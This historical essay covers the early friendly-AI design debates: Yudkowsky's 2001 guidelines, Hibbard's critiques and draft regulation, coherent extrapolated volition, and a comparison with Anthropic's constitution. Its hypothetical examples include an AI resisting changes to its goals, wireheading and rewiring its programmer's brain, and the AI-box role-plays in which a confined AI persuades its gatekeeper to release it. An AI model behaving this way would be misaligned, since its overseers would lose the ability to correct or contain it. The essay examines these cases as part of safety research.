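# Early debates on friendly AI design principles and a common safety standard for AI developers

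## Who was debating, and what they meant by friendly AI

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose builders have shaped its goals so that its actions benefit humanity, even if it becomes far more capable than they are. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied it to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and called for them to take "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions". He did not prescribe their internal design. A Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship, or any other human instinct, as long as people would call its behavior friendly.

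Between about 2001 and 2014, a small community of researchers and forum writers debated how to build friendly AI and whether all AI developers should have to follow the same rules. Most of the debate took place on mailing lists and blogs, and nobody yet knew how to build the machines they were discussing.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, when he was twenty. The founders used "singularity" to mean the moment when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, and at first they wanted to hasten it. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving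 Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. The Institute intended to build such an AI, and in 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language to help create it, but abandoned the language in 2003.

The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations, and in May 2006 the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that became annual, took place at Stanford University. In 2007 the Institute expanded its mission from developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, to also fostering a research community around the subject. The same year Ben Goertzel, a developer with his own AGI design, became its director of research, and in 2008 an Institute grant helped him start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He stepped down in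 2010, after the Institute had lost interest in OpenCog. By 2013 the Institute's mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such a system itself only "as necessary". In January of that year, after selling the Summit, it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in April it announced a shift from public outreach to mathematical research.

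These changes of wording matter for the debate because a group that expects to build the first AGI itself mostly needs good design rules, but it has to care how other people behave once it expects somebody else to get there first.

The Institute was tiny. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011 and put its spending at about $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000 (Yudkowsky's), and a handful of fellows who got room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received over the previous year. Receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and Timelines records that thieves took $118,803 that year, nearly a fifth as much. At the time of the interview, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Others were trying to publish papers in academic venues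 or working on the theoretical question of how a system could keep rewriting its own code and still hold on to one overall goal. The staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival, but he was far from convinced that this was the right team to prevent it.

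No one was close to building AGI. The Institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), described every existing AI as a mere tool and mentioned only one project advanced enough to take even "baby steps" toward Friendliness. The Institute believed that true AI could arrive within ten years, but admitted that this was not a cautious estimate. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that OpenCog was running characters in a virtual sandbox, with built-in drives to keep up their energy and reduce their uncertainty about the world. The developers had not yet chosen even the characters' social drives with friendliness in mind.

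### Where they argued, and who they were

The oldest forum, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), opened in February 2000 as a mailing list on superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technologies. A separate AGI list drew people trying to build general-purpose systems. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote at length. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts as the initial material for his own site, LessWrong, which also became the Institute's main recruiting ground. The AGI conferences, held from 2008, were the place to meet working developers in person. Yudkowsky planned to attend the 2011 conference, at Google, partly in the hope of finding people for a future friendly AI team.

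Bill Hibbard came from outside this circle. He worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on software that turns weather data into 3D animations, and he published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. Goertzel and Pitt name him as the careful advocate of government regulation. Goertzel was an insider. In 2001, as chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, he supplied an admiring blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*, but by 2010 he was publicly arguing against requiring developers to prove an AGI safe before they build it.

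Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, spent part of 2011 working with his colleague Anna Salamon to get the Institute's ideas into academic journals. In 2005 he had been the third "gatekeeper" in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human to let it out, using only conversation. Shulman let it out, as both previous gatekeepers had. Three games among acquaintances are weak evidence about real machines, but they help explain why this group had so little faith in confining an AI.

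### AGI, self-improvement and takeoff

AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines AGI as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the range that a human can manage, and contrasts it with "narrow" AI. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was narrow because it could not do unrelated tasks such as booking a flight. Systems between these two extremes are much harder to classify. Goertzel and Pitt report that a workshop of about a dozen AGI specialists, convened largely to devise tests that would distinguish AGI from narrow AI, reached no definite conclusion. The lack of a clear test is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate AGI but not ordinary software.

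The friendly AI writers worried most about recursive self-improvement. An AI that became better than its programmers at designing AI could improve its own design, and each improvement would make it a better designer, so the next would come more easily. Salamon (2011) wrote that such an AI "improves the thing that does the improving". Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explained the effect with bonds. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gains the same amount each year, so total gains grow as y = mt, where m is the rate and t is time. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has dy/dt = my, whose solution is y = e^(mt). Starting from one unit at a rate of 10 percent a year, the first investor has 6 units in all after fifty years and the second has 148.

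A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the timescale as days or hours in its glossary. For example, a program might match its programmers on Monday and surpass every living scientist by Friday. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI takeoff*, perhaps because learning needs more computing power than the hardware can supply, or because the AI has to wait for the results of real-world experiments. The boundary between the two was never firm, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had already counted "months or years" as slow.

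Yudkowsky thought a soft takeoff unlikely. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* that a process that feeds on itself should either fizzle out or explode, which the community called "FOOM". Progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation alone does not distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted he couldn't calculate the curve. He answered that estimating the size of the small gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth is a different problem from predicting the asteroid's path.

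The answer is fair only if the gap is small, and the essay doesn't measure it. Growth can also continue without fizzling or exploding. If dy/dt equals the square root of y, for instance, y grows forever, roughly as the square of time, with no sudden jump. So the argument makes a hard takeoff a real possibility but falls well short of showing that it is the default.

Hanson expected something far more gradual. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likens his view to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. He and Yudkowsky debated the question on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two debated it again in person in June 2011. Shulman also took part, and the collected debate, under the names of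 Yudkowsky and Hanson, includes his pieces on brain emulation and hard takeoff.

If takeoff is hard, the goals of the first successful system may determine the outcome before any committee can respond, so its builders have to avoid every irrecoverable error on the first attempt. A soft takeoff leaves time to notice mistakes, compare designs and pass laws.

### Supergoals, and the trouble with Asimov's laws

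A supergoal is a goal an AI pursues for its own sake. All its other goals are subgoals, worth pursuing only because they lead to the supergoal. In Yudkowsky's example, someone puts a dry sponge in water because they want a wet one, and would have no reason to do so otherwise.

Putting a goal at the wrong level can be dangerous. *What is Friendly AI?* imagines an AI in a car factory whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. When the managers decide they want red cars instead, the AI predicts that a new goal would lead it to paint fewer cars green. That is a bad outcome by its only measure, so it resists the change. It does so because the programmers failed to mark its goal as open to correction, not out of malice or a wish for freedom. If green paint had been a subgoal of giving customers the cars they want, the switch to red would have caused no conflict.

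Many people's first idea for a safe machine was, and still is, a short list of commands. The best-known list is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in full in a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Yudkowsky called the Laws purely a literary device, though he could see the attraction of a ban without exceptions, which seems to leave no loophole for a machine to exploit.

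One of his reasons was that the Laws guard against the wrong danger. They treat the robot as hostile by nature and try to restrain it. But an AI has only the nature its programmers give it, so their task is to build a will that is friendly from the start. *What is Friendly AI?* states, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

He also thought that imposed rules would not last, because an AI would treat a rule that conflicted with its other goals as an error to fix. The programmers would have to add an inhibition to protect the rule, another to protect that inhibition, and more to block each new line of thought that might lead around them. Every gain in the AI's intelligence would then be a threat to the programmers. Goertzel and Pitt raise a different problem, which is that human values are probably too complex to capture in any compact set of logical rules.

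Yudkowsky kept some firm rules, which he called "ethical injunctions". An AI should never break them, he argued, because an apparently good reason for breaking one is more likely to be a mistake than a real exception. But he wanted the AI to share the reason for the rule. His case against Asimov is strong against the view that commands alone would be enough, but weaker if programmers turn out to be unable to design an AI's will, because outside restraint, however crude, may then be most of what they have.

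### Rules for machines, for researchers and for several developers at once

Participants in these years used "AI safety" to describe quite different kinds of proposals, so they often argued past each other.

A *design principle* is a rule about how an AI system works or what it values, for example that it should treat its supergoals as possibly mistaken. A single team can adopt one without permission. Its weakness is that it doesn't bind other teams.

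A *research norm* is a shared expectation about how AI researchers should behave, and it rests on persuasion and reputation. One of the Institute's own norms, as its staff described it to Karnofsky, was to be wary of releasing ideas generally useful for building AGI, because someone careless might use them to build it first. Karnofsky doubted that the danger outweighed the benefits, and he pointed out that marketable inventions would have been good evidence of the Institute's competence. Norms tend to put those who follow them at a disadvantage, because the only penalty for ignoring them is the disapproval of colleagues.

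A *safety standard* is a requirement that several developers have to meet, whether by agreement or by law. Hibbard wanted governments to set one. A standard can reach careless developers only if it specifies whom it covers and inspectors can tell whether a given system complies. It also has to work internationally. Goertzel and Pitt wondered whether regulation would push AGI work underground or to the places with the loosest rules.

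The sentence "Check an AI's goals before letting it rewrite itself" is a design principle in an engineer's manual, a norm in a conference talk and a standard in a statute. An objection to it in one of these roles may not apply in another. For example, the check might work perfectly but be impossible for an outsider to verify, which is a problem for the standard but not necessarily for the design principle.

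Since 2024, MIRI has called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which would be about as binding as a safety standard could be. In 2001, its founders leaned against regulation. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation with a minus sign, and most of the document's 278 pages are about how to design the AI.

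## The Singularity Institute's design guidelines of 2001

By April 2001, the Institute had published its Guidelines on Friendly AI, a short list of recommendations for people building AI. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind them at length in *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute began circulating in draft that spring. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, he billed the draft as the first specific proposal for design features that would make an AI benevolent. Version 1.0 followed on June 15.

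Nobody had tried the guidelines. When the journalist Declan McCullagh wrote about the Institute in April, Yudkowsky (2001) told him by email that it had no code and was begging for the money to write some. He also wished the article had discussed the actual ideas. He wrote that any fool could design a system that works when nothing goes wrong, and that this was why his text ran to 740 kilobytes.

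The institute published design rules so early for the sake of compatibility. *What is Friendly AI?* compares the problem to the Y2K bug: storing years as four digits takes almost no effort if programmers think of it in advance, but a great deal if they have to do it later. Yudkowsky also ruled out solutions that depended on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, and he assumed that nobody would be able to restrain it by force. Even under these strict conditions, he expected friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI would need.

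### The eight recommendations

The list opens with a *Friendliness-topped goal system*, in which friendliness is the only supergoal and every other goal, including self-improvement, is a subgoal. An AI that also valued efficiency or self-improvement for its own sake would eventually have to choose between that and people's welfare, and might choose wrongly. In Yudkowsky's diagram of a commercial data-mining program, efficiency matters because it helps fulfill users' requests, and fulfilling requests matters because it usually leads to friendliness.

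The second recommendation, a *cleanly causal goal system*, deals with the word "usually". In *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of the long document, Alex_Altair explains that a subgoal in such a system is only a belief that one event leads to another. This guards against "subgoal stomp", where a subgoal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve. The data-mining program might be 98 percent confident that fulfilling a request leads to friendliness, which leaves it room to discover exceptions. Yudkowsky's example of an exception was a request from Saddam Hussein. If fulfilling requests had some value of its own, the program would have to weigh that value against the harm. In a cleanly causal system it doesn't, because fulfilling a request that leads only to harm has no value. Value also doesn't pass automatically down a chain of events. Faking trial results may get a drug approved, and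 approved drugs usually help patients, but it doesn't follow that faking results helps patients.

The third recommendation, *probabilistic supergoal content*, deals with an AI that refuses correction, like the car-painting machine that insists on green. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3. By the AI's current standards, blocking them satisfies all three supergoals and giving way satisfies only two, so it resists. Yudkowsky's solution was to have the AI treat its supergoals as hypotheses that might be wrong.

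Attaching a number to each goal is not enough, and Yudkowsky was careful about this. A system with adjustable "probabilities" on its goals may be mathematically the same as one with adjustable strengths, and it could end up pursuing whatever events turn the strengths up. What counts is what the probability is about. He distinguished three things an AI might mean by trying to be friendly:

- It might be trying to satisfy whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". Then it can replace the contents with something easier, a failure known as wireheading.
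- It might be trying to satisfy one particular description. That stops the cheating, but it also stops the programmers from improving the description.
- It might be trying to achieve something outside itself, of which its current description is an approximation, with, say, a 92 percent chance of being right.

Only an AI of the last kind has a reason both to accept improvements to its goals and to leave them unchanged otherwise. Yudkowsky called this *external reference semantics*, and most of the rest of the design depends on it.

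The fourth recommendation, *acquisition of Friendliness sources*, is that the AI should learn why its programmers judge as they do as well as what they conclude. Otherwise, their blind spots could become permanent. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a message to the SL4 list, wrote that the whole document was meant to answer how to make sure "it doesn't matter who the programmers are". The AI would begin by borrowing its programmers' moral verdicts. It would then model what produced those verdicts and separate what was peculiar to one person from what nearly all humans share, such as the pleasure of helping someone. It could try out the model with that emotion at typical or maximum strength. If the programmers recognized the result as a more altruistic philosophy than their own, the AI would rely a little less on them and a little more on humanity. But the programmers' approval is still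 the test at every early step, so a bias that all of them share could pass.

*Causal validity semantics* applies the same doubt to the AI's own design. The AI models the process that created it and judges which parts of that process were sound, so that it can recover from an error in its architecture as well as from a badly chosen goal. *What is Friendly AI?* gives a factual example, in which an AI believes that the sky is blue only because a programmer typed it in. When the programmer adds that the sky is purple at night, the AI should revise its belief, since the new statement comes from the same source, which has had time to notice a mistake. An AI designed this way would treat its goals and its code the same way.

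*Injunctions*, the sixth item, are the firm rules described earlier, and they guard against plausible reasoning that ends in disaster. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that concludes it can't trust anything its programmers have done since its creation. A superhuman AI might conceivably be right, but in a younger AI this conclusion almost certainly indicates a malfunction, so he considered it a good subject for an injunction.

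The seventh recommendation, *self-modeling of fallibility*, calls for the AI to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, because a deluded AI could otherwise dismiss the programmers who could correct it. For example, after reading about human psychology on the internet, the AI might decide there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. It could then accept nothing on their word with more than 99.8 percent confidence. Yudkowsky hoped that it would put the chance of its own self-enclosing delusion above 2 percent, giving it more reason to doubt itself than to doubt them. He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", exercises in which the AI works out what it would have done with a cruder goal system and whether it would have noticed the flaw.

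The last guideline is *controlled ascent*, in which an AI on the brink of a hard takeoff holds off at its programmers' request while they finish the work on friendliness. This is meant to keep its power from growing faster than its goals develop. A pause gives rivals time to catch up, so Yudkowsky wanted it to be short compared with the usual gaps between projects. He acknowledged that the scheme would break down if there were enough computing power that people could evolve an AI by brute force without understanding it. Friendliness would then become the largest expense, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects in that situation, but not with a hundred.

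According to Alex_Altair's summary, the eight guidelines become necessary at different stages of an AI's development. External reference semantics is needed once an AI can resist changes to its goals or form the idea of protecting them. Causal validity semantics can wait until the AI can suspect that its makers were wrong about nearly everything. All eight must be in place before a hard takeoff is even remotely possible.

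### One correction, worked through

Yudkowsky illustrated the features with four versions of a conversation. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI has fixed goals and carries on despite the programmer's protest. The second has been given a higher goal, to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its goals, so it decides to rewire the programmer's brain. The third understands that its goals are supposed to result from what a sane programmer wants. It accepts the correction at once, but it has already turned the Midwest into copies of the programmer. The fourth remembers that it has misunderstood instructions before, judges that a ten-second delay would matter very little, and asks the programmer before acting.

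Some arithmetic shows why the answer would change its mind. Call the plan X, and suppose that the AI is 90 percent sure X is friendly. It also has beliefs about how its programmer reacts to good and bad plans. Yudkowsky spread these over 100,000 imaginary worlds:

| | Programmer calls X friendly | Programmer calls X unfriendly | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
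| X is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer calls X unfriendly, only 9,009 worlds remain possible, and X is unfriendly in 9,000 of them. That one statement lowers the AI's confidence that X is friendly from 90 percent to 0.1 percent. Approval would instead raise it to 99.86 percent. Silence would raise it to 95.24 percent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad plan than a good one.

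Besides a reason to believe the programmer's correction, the AI needs a reason not to prevent it. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's description of friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right. The plan then has an 81 percent chance of being friendly. In most decisions, the doubt about the description affects every option equally and cancels out, but not when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because that option also loses the chance to correct the description. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI that asks its programmers has a 90 percent chance of acting on the right version of friendliness, whichever version that is, and one that doesn't ask has a 50 percent chance. The AI can therefore see that asking is better without knowing what the answer will be.

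The AI now reaches the opposite conclusion about G3. The programmers' attempt to delete G3 is evidence that it was never part of friendliness, so a future self without it should do better by the standard the AI cares about.

This solution is elegant but has two weak points. The first is that the AI trusts its programmers' statements because the programmers told it to. Yudkowsky acknowledged this circularity but argued that it does no harm if the programmers really are reliable. He also thought no design could avoid it, since a smart enough AI will eventually notice who wrote its code. The second is that if the AI caught its programmers in a deliberate lie, it would have reason to doubt everything else they had told it, including the assurance that they could be trusted.

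The other weakness is that the argument works only while the AI thinks its programmers know something about friendliness that it doesn't. Yudkowsky intended this, and wrote that a grown-up Friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from another human. That is fine if the AI has grown up well, but an AI that has become confident in a mistaken idea of friendliness will ignore its programmers because of the same reasoning that once made it listen to them.

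### What Hibbard found missing

On May 9, 2003, Hibbard posted a list of objections to the Guidelines on the AGI and SL4 mailing lists. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) first made a political objection, arguing that only government regulation could make wealthy organizations build safe AI. The other objections were technical, and one concerned the wording of the recommendations. Recommendation 4 used "valid" and "good" without defining them rigorously, recommendation 7 did the same with "mistaken", and recommendation 5 relied on "programmers' intentions". The programmers or the AI itself would have to decide what these words meant, so a company could interpret "good" as whatever served its own interests and still follow the Guidelines.

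Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceding that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed it was alarming that he didn't have one yet. But he had never meant the Guidelines to bind people who didn't want to follow them, and he thought it hopeless to force friendliness on an unwilling builder.

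He went further and said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject deeply enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. Taken literally, this means that the Guidelines help only researchers who do not need them, and that they cannot serve as a common standard, whose main purpose is to improve the work of developers who understand less.

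In the long document, the AI works out what friendliness is by sorting the contents of human minds into what everyone shares, what varies by degree along a bell curve, and what belongs to one personality. It then builds an ideal altruism from the shared and bell-curve material. Hibbard next pointed out that only a superintelligence could do this, and that the values guiding the AI's learning until then were not rigorously specified. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI shouldn't be acting in the world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He accepted that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. Hibbard (2003), in a rejoinder under the same subject line, agreed about restricting young AIs but noted that this one would need access to large numbers of people to learn what they share. These two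 demands are in tension, but perhaps both can be met, because an AI can read a lot about people without doing anything to them.

The argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, was less productive. Hibbard said that Bayesian reasoning, the kind of updating in the table above, was important but could not produce intelligence by itself. He argued that a mind also needs experience and rewards, and that reasoning develops because it helps work out which past actions earned a reward. Yudkowsky misread this as a proposal for non-Bayesian reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine, and added that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had only described a Bayesian way to do reinforcement learning, not shown that one emerges from the other. He added that learning came before reasoning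 in the evolution of brains.

The mathematical dispute was not resolved, but Hibbard's guess about how people would build AI has been more accurate. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and they use it on neural networks that have no written list of goals where a supergoal could be marked as uncertain.

Yudkowsky has the stronger case on recommendation 5. Hibbard argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will model the events that created it and judge them, so causal validity belongs in a theory of intelligence and adds nothing to safety. But the system will judge those events by the values it already has. An AI that wants green cars might understand that its goal came from a typing error and still approve of the error. The recommendation was meant to build in a wish to correct such a goal, and understanding where the goal came from doesn't supply that wish.

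### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced Yudkowsky's account of what a friendly AI should aim at. He presented the new theory as an update to that one part of the subject, and not the most difficult part. He thought that keeping a goal intact while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that choosing a nice goal was harder. The hardest problem, in his view, was designing a framework in which the programmers' goal would not turn out to wipe out humanity. For example, he imagined an AI trained to make humans smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

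The theory starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would honor his decision but disappoint him. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. In another case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the wish if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

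Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone. The AI's first task is to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish we were, and had grown up farther together. It acts on the result only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Perhaps there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee.
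- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the whole calculation proves too chaotic, the young AI must not guess, but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself,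 or shut down in a controlled way.

The largest change from 2001 was the starting point. The earlier AI began with its programmers' ethics and worked back toward humanity's, while respecting each person's wishes as long as nobody else got hurt. As late as 2002, Yudkowsky was leaning toward an AI with a moral philosophy of its own. In 2004 he wanted a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" that would calculate what people themselves would decide. The goal was still something outside the AI, which the AI was uncertain about and could get wrong, but it was now defined somewhat more clearly, as a fact about human minds.

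Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) credited the new theory with no longer depending on the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken". But the theory still didn't specify what would motivate the system while it was developing, and Hibbard doubted that anything could become intelligent without rewards, because both brains and evolution rely on them. He also thought the extrapolation would probably fail to converge, because a prediction of humanity's future is a spread of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them.

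Yudkowsky had planned for that outcome with the safe shutdown. Hibbard's answer, the best point in the critique, is that if the Institute's AI declines to act, nothing prevents another group from building a superintelligence by some other method. Goertzel set out his own doubts about the theory in 2010.

Two of Hibbard's other objections are weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for imagining one AI that can't tell people from smiley faces and another that recognizes human screams. But the smiley-face AI could know exactly what a person is and still have a goal that drawings satisfy. Hibbard also objected to the Institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. The theorem doesn't show that the claim about the AI's goal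 is one of those statements, and programmers are free to choose a design for which they can find a proof.

Still, Hibbard was right to be suspicious of the plan. In 2011, by their own account to Karnofsky, the Institute's staff were still working on the problem Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward in 2004.

### The same problem in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faces a version of the problem that recommendation 3 was meant to solve. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, which describes how its general-access models should behave and which it also uses to train them. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first and ethics second when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety priority on the grounds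 that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in 2001. A system's builders may have got its values wrong, so it should leave them able to fix it. He too expected this need to pass as the AI matured.

Yudkowsky's AI accepts correction because it is unsure whether it is right and calculates that it could learn from being corrected. But an AI with flawed values may also misjudge how sure it should be. Anthropic instead ranks oversight above the model's own ethical judgment, so a model that is wrongly confident about ethics still has a reason not to resist correction. The drawback is that a model with good values would generally have to defer too, even when its overseers are wrong.

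Hibbard's complaint about undefined words also applies here, since someone has to decide which oversight is "appropriate". Yudkowsky hoped to build the willingness to accept correction into the structure of the goal system, whereas Anthropic has to train the model to accept correction and then test whether the training worked.

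## Bill Hibbard's draft AI regulation of 2003

The political objection in Hibbard's critique of May 9, 2003 started a three-week argument that led him to write a draft law. He proposed regulating learning machines above a certain speed, building part of the enforcement into computer chips, and setting up international inspections like those for nuclear weapons. Governments have since adopted or considered measures like several of these, but none has copied the draft's central rule, which specified what a powerful machine may value.

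### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

*Creating Friendly AI* had dismissed regulation in a few pages. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to get friendliness right. He thought a committee or Congress would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible, and he had little trust in people's sense of what is plausible. Every mandatory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable", "nontamperable" or something similar. He expected people who thought in those terms to consider an AI's ability to revise its own goals a loophole, although this ability was the core of his design.

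He granted that a review board could help the least competent of the leading projects if the board understood the subject better than that project did, even if it understood less than the average researcher. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he preferred to trust the process by which the smartest people end up in front. The two options are more evenly matched than he suggested, because if one unfriendly AI can destroy humanity, the least competent of the leading projects is the most worrying, unless its incompetence also keeps it from finishing first.

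Compliance would also be hard to inspect. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their own blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can check that fairly easily and, with more difficulty, might also confirm that an AI project uses external reference semantics. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether programmers had fooled themselves when they explained their reasons to the AI. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into self-contained parts). Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He concluded that no law could be objectively verifiable in court and also guarantee a friendly AI. That is a very demanding standard, since building codes are worth having even though they don't guarantee that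 a house will stand.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky rejected a ban. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged humanity to give up AI and some other dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing should first get rid of nuclear weapons, as a test case. He also argued that a ban obeyed by only some countries would give the lead to governments and factions less likely to care about friendliness.

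Yudkowsky's worry about brute force is also a good argument for limiting computers, because faster hardware makes it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one friendly. He thought somebody with a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain might create an AI by accident. He concluded that friendly AI should come soon, before computers got much faster, because he didn't believe anyone could slow them down. A reader who thought governments could control fast computers might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

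### Who would choose the values

Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by wealthy organizations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The owners would choose the AIs' values, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue political and military power. Well-meaning researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but would not control how they were used, because they would publish them, sell them or produce them for hire. A government might even seize the work and forbid its publication, as had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. Hibbard expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules like those on cars, household chemicals and pollution, and a broad public movement to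 support it.

Yudkowsky, who feared accidents far more than greed, answered the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values fair to all of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that a person with such an understanding of morality would use it for something small and mean. Anyone without that knowledge would lose control of the AI whatever values they intended, so he described people competing to set an AI's values as competing over "who gets to commit suicide".

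His point about accidents is serious, but he gave no evidence that technical skill and generosity go together. Brilliant physicists have built nuclear weapons for both democracies and dictatorships.

In the same message, he wrote that none of his guidelines could make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them. He allowed that there might be simpler rules that even people who didn't understand intelligence could follow safely, but he couldn't write them. He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on. Hibbard replied to each on May 11.

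| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence involves understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same designs. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but powerful organizations will get hold of the essential ones. |
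| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses how AIs evolve and how to train young ones. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | They already regulate nuclear power. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
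| Society and the builders will disagree about settings that officials can understand, and this conflict matters more than the builders' greater competence. | Some organizations will have such motives. An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people. |

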